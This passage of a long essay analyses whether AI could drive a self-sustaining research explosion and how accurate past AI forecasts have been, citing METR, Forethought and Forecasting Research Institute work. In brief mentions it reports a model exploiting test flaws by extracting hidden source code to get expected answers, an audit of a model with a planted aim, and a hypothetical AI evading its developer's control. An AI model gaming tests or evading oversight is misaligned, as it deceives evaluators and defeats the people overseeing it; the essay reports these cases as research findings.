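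Roodman's equation includes only output, so it can't represent a loop that breaks and later starts again. Someone who doubts that AI will replace people in research by 2047 can accept his arithmetic and still give an explosion by then a low probability. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the steady growth of the last two centuries suggests, and he doesn't treat infinite output as a literal forecast.

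### Whether research gets harder faster than researchers get better

In 1998, Hanson raised the main objection to an AI explosion. People usually make the easiest improvements first, so a smarter machine would be better at finding improvements, but the remaining ones would be harder. Whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger, or in the notation above, on whether *e* is positive.

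The philosopher David Thorstad made a longer case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He noted that chip makers in recent years needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density as they did in the early 1970s. He also argued that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that computers face physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in tasks such as chess.

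The chip example is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. It is weaker evidence against an explosion, because better chips did not produce more chip designers, whereas better AI software could produce more AI researchers. The conclusion from the chess example depends on the scale used to measure skill. Even if Elo ratings rise linearly, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected ratio of points won to points lost by ten, so that ratio grows exponentially.

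In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reduced the dispute to a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips do all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the extra effort produces more than one further doubling, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

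In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden assumed that *r* was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They also assumed that full automation would at first multiply the pace of software progress by between 2 and 32, and that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching its limits. They estimated a chance of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% for ten years. Because they treated equal proportional changes in *r* as equally likely, about 58% of their probability for *r* lies above 1. They still had to judge where each range should begin and end, and a range for *r* of 0.2 to 1.8 would have put only about 27% above 1.

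### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to compare the feedback with data. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model this happens when

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

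Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Forethought calls the return to research *r* and estimated it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year.

They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' scores on many tests. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, which makes the last factor about 6.5. The condition then holds if a one-point improvement in the model raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

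They had little evidence about the actual gain. Anthropic staff had reported being about four times as productive with the company's Claude Mythos Preview, and the index had risen by 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. With these figures, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, so the feedback would have to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain an acceleration.

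Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they list earlier estimates that would change the answer. In one, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the other direction, they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

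| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Both | 7% | 4% |

One plausible change reverses the conclusion. But using the tenfold figure may also require a higher estimate of research effort, which would reduce the return again. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

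In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Using the survey's gains of 1.4 to 2 times in Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives a shortfall of about 3.5 to 7 times, which overlaps with his range. Much of the difference between the two estimates could therefore come from different assumptions about how much AI helps the people who build it.

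The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9%, but the gain over the last 4 would be 17% per point, above the threshold.

### How much AI has sped up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Yet Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in the speed of its research. These findings can both be true, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 74% as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast.

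METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a newer estimate. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data about Anthropic's staff, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their central figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

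Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two figures therefore conflict less than they may appear to. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

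Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. METR warned that the tests cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

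Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model was less than about 4.5 index points better than Mythos 5, that doubling would exceed the 15% threshold. But METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and wording, and cited research in which people struggled to answer such questions accurately.

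### Faster progress without an explosion

Even a reliable finding that progress has doubled in speed would not show whether the acceleration can sustain itself. In the growth equation, doubling *k* doubles the speed but does not affect whether *e* is positive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with its own model, in which rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. The model also allows self-amplification to arise across several companies that share improvements, even if no single company's feedback is strong enough to produce it.

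The condition of Cunningham and colleagues has a similar consequence. Let *L* be the product of their three factors. If outside inputs grow at a steady rate and *L* is below 1, feedback eventually multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by 1/(1 − *L*). The growth rate doubles if *L* is 0.5 and rises tenfold if *L* is 0.9, but in both cases it then levels off instead of increasing forever. METR's finding is therefore consistent with an *L* well below 1, but also with the early stage of a process in which *L* is above 1.

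Progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves, including a hyperbolic one that reaches infinity, to four measures of AI ability and tested each curve on data that had not been used to fit it. On three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. A new technique can produce this pattern even if people do all the research.

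A longer record would help distinguish a new steady rate from continuing acceleration. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months. But METR said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the review.

### Models that agree about the past

More data on past progress won't always show which model is right. Researchers often assume that an AI model's capability *C* is the efficiency of its software, *A*, multiplied by the computing power used to train it, *T*. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative:

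*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. Here better software helps only if there is enough computing power to take advantage of it. As long as *A* stays below *T*, both formulas give exactly the same capability, so no record from that period can tell them apart.

Suppose *T* stays at 100 while AI researchers improve the software. Raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability under either formula. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 multiplies capability by 100 under the usual formula but adds nothing under the alternative. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips is therefore possible only under the usual formula.

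Past improvements in software have helped large training runs more than small ones, which is evidence against the usual formula. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, developers may have found such improvements because they expected computing power to keep growing and looked for ways to use it. If the supply had been fixed, they might have found different ones.

A model may also omit a part of the process that AI can't improve. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and further work on that stage saves almost nothing. While efficiency is still rising quickly, the gains may look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

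Progress might also accelerate only in tasks that are easy to check, such as writing code, while judgment and the ability to learn in unfamiliar surroundings improve slowly. Other omissions make the basic model too pessimistic. Better AI brings in revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their 15% threshold because it works more slowly, but including it would lower the threshold.

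### What would narrow the uncertainty

Better measurements can narrow the uncertainty in two parameters, the size of *r* and the gain in research from a better model. Which equations a forecaster should use depends on whether computing power limits what new software can do and whether gains on tests carry over to other work. The table pairs each uncertainty with a way to reduce it, mostly taken from the list of data that Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish or collect.

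| Uncertainty | Where it lies | Useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Parameter | Computing power used to train recent models; spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers |
| Research gained from a better model | Parameter | Randomised trials that give some teams a newer model than others |
| Whether researchers can make up for scarce computing power | Choice of model | Trials that vary the number of researchers and their computing power separately |
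| Whether better software needs more chips | Choice of model | Tests of the same software improvements at several sizes of training run |
| Whether gains on tests spread to other work | Choice of model | Records linking AI use on particular tasks to what firms produce |

Some of these would be expensive. A cheaper alternative to varying staff and computing power would be to ask a company's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The simplest step would be for companies to publish figures they already have. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that leading AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas.

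A forecaster can give a probability without knowing which model is right. She might give 50% to models with strong bottlenecks and 30% to models without them, and put the chance of self-sustaining acceleration by 2036 at 5% in the first group and 60% in the second. If she leaves the other 20% for the possibility that none of her models apply, her overall probability is between about 20% and 40%, depending on how likely she thinks acceleration is in that case. Experiments on how much computing power limits research could change the 50% and the 30%, while a better estimate of *r* would change the chances within each group.

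Vinge would reject an assumption behind all these estimates of *r*, that effort by AI researchers produces discoveries in the same way as effort by people. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption so that they can use the record of human research. It is reasonable while AI mainly helps people with their work, as METR found at Anthropic, but much less secure for minds that differ from ours in kind. Companies could check it by measuring the return again as AI does more of the research, but only if progress is slow enough for them to finish. METR's review took 11 weeks, which is short compared with a change in pace over a year but too long if, as Vinge imagined, the world could be transformed within a day or two.

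## Have forecasts of AI carried information?

Nobody can yet measure how superhuman researchers would change the pace of discovery, but people have been forecasting AI for decades, and we can now check many of those forecasts. If they were no more accurate than guesses, that would support the view that numerical forecasts of AI are unreliable, while greater accuracy would show that they carried information on the questions people asked, though perhaps not on others.

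### How to score a probability

No single event can refute a forecast of 5%, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, though, about one in twenty of the events a person rates at 5% should happen, and about four in five of those she rates at 80%. Her calibration is how closely her stated probabilities match the actual frequencies.

Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, somebody who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help her neighbours decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, also depends on how well the forecasts tell one day from another. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst. Always saying 30% gives an average score of 0.21. Correctly giving half the days a 60% chance of rain and the other half no chance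 gives an average of 0.12.

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a forecaster gives 5% to an event that happens, she scores (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If the event doesn't happen, she scores 0.0025, and a forecast of 50% still scores 0.25. Forecasting 50% every time therefore guarantees a score of 0.25, a natural baseline for someone who knows nothing. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes a rescaled score, the Brier Index, which gives 50% to a person who always forecasts 50% and 100% to one with perfect foresight.

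Anyone can beat a coin flip by giving low odds to strange events, since most of them don't happen. It is harder to beat a simple forecast that nothing will change, or that the latest trend will continue.

### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its 2022 extinction tournament partly to learn whether people who forecast accurately over a few years hold particular views about the coming century. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%.

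Those questions will stay open for decades, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probabilities that each group gave to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
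| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and one of 8.6% scores 0.84. Both are far worse than a coin flip.

These four misses may really be a single error. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. If a single advance in language models caused all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the four figures. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some forecasting experts see the misses as one error and expect AI forecasts to become more accurate again. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting them slightly works poorly for AI. They think a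 bold theory may do better, such as the idea that models keep improving predictably as developers make them larger.

The participants expected too much progress in green technology, so they weren't slow to expect change in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also predicted that machines would capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did.

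Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that trends would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions.

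The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. A score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of a person's skill, so the study could have missed a weak correlation. Still, nobody can yet use these results to tell whether the experts or the superforecasters were closer to the truth about extinction.

### Forecasts for a single year

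A survey of 421 people gives a more favourable picture. Most of them had heard about it from the AI Digest's newsletter or X account. At the start of 2025, half the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which many respondents would have known about.

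| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
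| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On all five tests, the median forecast was closer to the result than the starting score was, though only slightly closer on SWE-Bench Verified, so these forecasts carried information that a no-change rule lacked. The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. A no-change rule would have been much more accurate on public concern. They also underestimated the three companies' revenue by nearly half. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion.

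The forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question, but three questions are far too few to judge their skill.

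Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests that near-term results may not separate the two groups because people can agree on how fast test scores will rise but disagree about how closely those scores relate to replacing human workers.

### A panel that keeps being surprised

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Nearly all the forecasts were well short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

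In a survey in late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best model would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

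A reader's comment on that report makes the miss look smaller. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them and 14% means about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2's result was a real improvement, but three extra problems are weak evidence that a forecast for 2030 came true five years early.

The panel's next test used METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. In April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year some model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)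 reports that on 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

If the record had doubled every seven months, the rate METR estimated in 2025, it would have grown from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.4 hours by December, almost exactly the experts' median. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. The experts may not have done this calculation, but their forecast fits a pace that recent data had already made doubtful.

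### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, tells a detailed story in which AI research is automated and superintelligence follows during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He accepted that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true, but thought it valuable to work through specific hypotheses. A story without probabilities can't be given a Brier score, so the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo and Lifland run, graded it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story.

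The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, though the project described at least one of them as easy.

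The figure of 65% depends on several choices. The project gave each category of prediction equal weight. Taking the median of all the individual predictions would have given 84%, partly because nearly half of them were about computing power. METR's task lengths were growing slightly faster than in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the speed on the project's published graph, which contained an error. The forecasters also chose how to grade their own forecast, but they published every prediction and result, so others can recalculate the figure with different weights.

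A forecaster can use such a grade to adjust the rest of the scenario. At 65% of the predicted speed, the scenario's progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This adjustment assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed.

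In early 2026 the project judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. The scenario has AI making research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October review of Anthropic tentatively implies that AI alone was making progress at the company about 1.7 times as fast. The two measures aren't quite the same, but by this one the scenario's prediction no longer looks far off. Zvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) says reality is now several months ahead of the scenario. It adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one.

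In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He writes that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Both findings could be correct, because a model can improve rapidly at well-specified tasks while remaining poor at the messier ones that make up much of a researcher's work.

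### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of when machines will match people have changed a lot. Before 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus put the first general AI system around the middle of this century. In July 2026, the median was October 2032. The Institute's panel is much more cautious. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expects them to agree in 2050. But the panel counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

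Forecasters should respond to news, so a large change in a forecast doesn't by itself show that the earlier one was foolish. But a forecaster who expects her date to keep getting earlier should move it now. Repeated moves in one direction therefore suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly, but one long slide toward earlier dates, much of it in the years around ChatGPT's release, is only weak evidence of that.

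The wording of a question can change a forecast as much as new developments in AI do. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. When it asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than workers, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the answers should have been close. A year earlier the dates had been 2060 and 2164, so a year of rapid progress moved them by 13 and 48 years, while changing one word in the 2023 survey moved the date by 69. In the 2022 survey, the median probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would cause this outcome, although the specific case can't be more likely than the general one.

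Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when people answered in odds instead of percentages and saw different examples. Readers of the Institute's announcement debated whether the experts' figures were affected in the same way. An Institute employee thought the effect was probably smaller for experts, because most of them already had considered views.

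Some survey results aren't probabilities. The panel described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of panellists would eventually choose each as the best match. A person might expect 23% of the panel to choose a scenario while thinking it almost impossible. The Institute at first presented the predicted shares as the chances of each scenario, then later corrected its report. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI.

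Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. That means a credence above 50%, and no such machine was built, so his Brier score is worse than 0.25. Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. No superhuman machine had been built by 2023, but he had predicted only the means to create one. The window he gave for its arrival, 2005 to 2030, is still open.

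### Extending the line

In 2025 METR measured the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, the length was about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised the record to about 3.6 hours by March 2026, and doubling every four months would have raised it to about 9.5 hours. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated its task length at 16 hours or more. After only 13 months, the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of at least four.

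Epoch AI's index of capabilities has been easier to extrapolate. Epoch estimated from data up to December 2025 that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. The best score rose by 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 a year. The two periods overlap, which makes this test of the estimate a little easier to pass.

These results are more consistent than they seem. Epoch found that its index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, and METR's data also show much faster doubling since that year. Anyone who fitted one line to the whole period from 2019 averaged a slow period with a fast one. Once forecasters knew about the change, extending the newer trend worked reasonably well. But they can't predict the next change by extending a trend, and they may not notice it in time. The acceleration in METR's October review came partly from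 models that Anthropic had not released, which a forecaster working from public models would have missed.

METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its tests include too few tasks of that length. In June, METR (2026) also found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

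METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker where a task needs judgment. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecast that extends the trend for checkable tasks may therefore be right about those tasks but still be wrong about when AI can run a research programme.

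### Wrong about the speed, or about what would happen

Many errors in the record are only about timing. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises its accuracy but lists some mistakes (the blog's author, Scott Alexander, also worked on *AI 2027*). Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022.

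Many people have instead overestimated AI's progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous problems in mathematics. None of the models solved one, so he scored 0.36. In the summer of 2026, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of these problems by the end of the year, which the blog counts as another underestimate. One of the problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations. If OpenAI's September claim about them holds up as a solution, the 5% forecast will score 0.90, and McLau will have been roughly right about what AI would do but a year too early.

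Kokotajlo's other mistake was to predict a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Changing the speed of his forecast would not correct this. *AI 2027* similarly has one company leading its rivals by three to nine months, whereas the AI Futures Project now puts the lead at two months at most. The scenario's story about secrecy and power depends heavily on that lead.

Sometimes a forecast cannot be scored because the terms of the question stop applying. The survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for the danger of persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April, so the forecasts had no result. *AI 2027* predicted that "finishes training" would become a bit of a misnomer because companies would keep updating their models, and the project thinks this has probably happened. If so, a forecast of when a company will finish training a model may have no clear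 result. Vinge expected a more severe form of this problem once minds can merge and a demographer no longer knows what to count.

Scores make such failures look rarer than they are, because a development that nobody thought to ask about doesn't lower anyone's score. A better check would be to have people list the most important events in AI at the end of a period, then count how many had appeared in earlier questions. Organisers could do this now for the 2022 tournament.

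### From a few years to a superhuman world

Forecasts usually get worse with distance. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 finding that superforecasters could predict which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Skill can therefore extend a forecaster's range from two months to ten, which is still far short of 2100. Astral Codex Ten reports only one known study of forecasts over 25 years. A review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

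Whether there will be a catastrophe by 2050 is a different kind of question from those already settled, as well as a more distant one. The probability depends on the chance that the Singularity will have happened by then, and on the chance of catastrophe with and without it. Test scores, revenue and task lengths bear mostly on when superhuman intelligence might arrive. None of the forecasts that have come due concerned what happens once it exists, so someone with a perfect record on them could be no better than anyone else at judging what superhuman systems would do.

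The failures don't rule out that a probability exists, either. If events that a group rates at 10% keep happening 40% of the time, an observer can learn to read the group's 10% as 40%, just as people can use a thermometer that always reads five degrees low. With AI the correction is hard to estimate, which is a reason for wide ranges. The misses may share a cause, and different groups missed in different directions. The 2022 superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, *AI 2027* mostly overestimated it for 2025, and the survey respondents were close on test scores.

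The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Other questions cover US spending on computer research and the share of people in work. The answers would show whether AI systems that score well on tests have also changed the economy, which near-term forecasters have found hard to predict.

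Better questions would be ones whose answers would change people's views about catastrophe. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

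Suppose such a question is whether an AI system will evade its developer's control for a month. A worried person gives this a 50% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, for a total of 20%. A sceptic gives it a 2% chance, and puts the risk at 3% if it happens and 0.06% if it doesn't, for a total of about 0.12%. The worried person's estimate of the risk starts at about 170 times the sceptic's. If the event happens, that ratio falls to 10. If it doesn't, both estimates fall by about half, so the ratio stays about the same. The outcome also tests their forecasts of 50% and 2%.

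*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes tournaments that would keep strict scoring for short-term questions while trying new ways to settle long-term debates. One obstacle is that people can rarely check conditional forecasts, such as the chance of catastrophe given superhuman AI, because the condition usually doesn't come true. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with a computer game about building civilizations, according to Astral Codex Ten. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position, change one thing, and see how often each result follows. They are using it to test AI forecasters, which about a year ago did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

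Developers could collect more relevant evidence by forecasting the results of their own safety tests. Before each audit like the one in which three of four teams found a planted aim, the auditors could state how likely they were to find it. Repeating this with increasingly capable models would show whether the auditors' calibration gets worse as the models approach their level of ability. If it didn't, people would have some reason to trust such forecasts about models slightly more capable than humans. A sharp decline would show roughly where the forecasts stop carrying information.

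## How to act when probabilities are missing

Companies and governments have to decide now how fast to develop AI, before anyone can check forecasts about superhuman machines. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that people should go ahead anyway. Scott Alexander replied that being unable to know the outcome does not imply that it will be fine.

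### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen (2023) wrote in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that most living Americans have known only a world that their country dominated and in which technology did not change radically. He expected AI to end the technological calm and thought American dominance was under strain too. When printing began, nobody foresaw its effects, which included both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, but Cowen would still choose to have the printing press. He concluded that people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, but nobody is good at predicting the later ones.

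Cowen called the right response "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely" and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He said thoughtful people talk themselves into expecting extinction because destroying things is easier than creating them. A story in which everything ends is therefore easier to tell than one in which a complicated world holds together, and people become gloomier the longer they argue. This may be a real bias, but it is hard to know how much to correct for it. Cowen also remarked that most people can't imagine living through radical change, which suggests a bias in the other direction.

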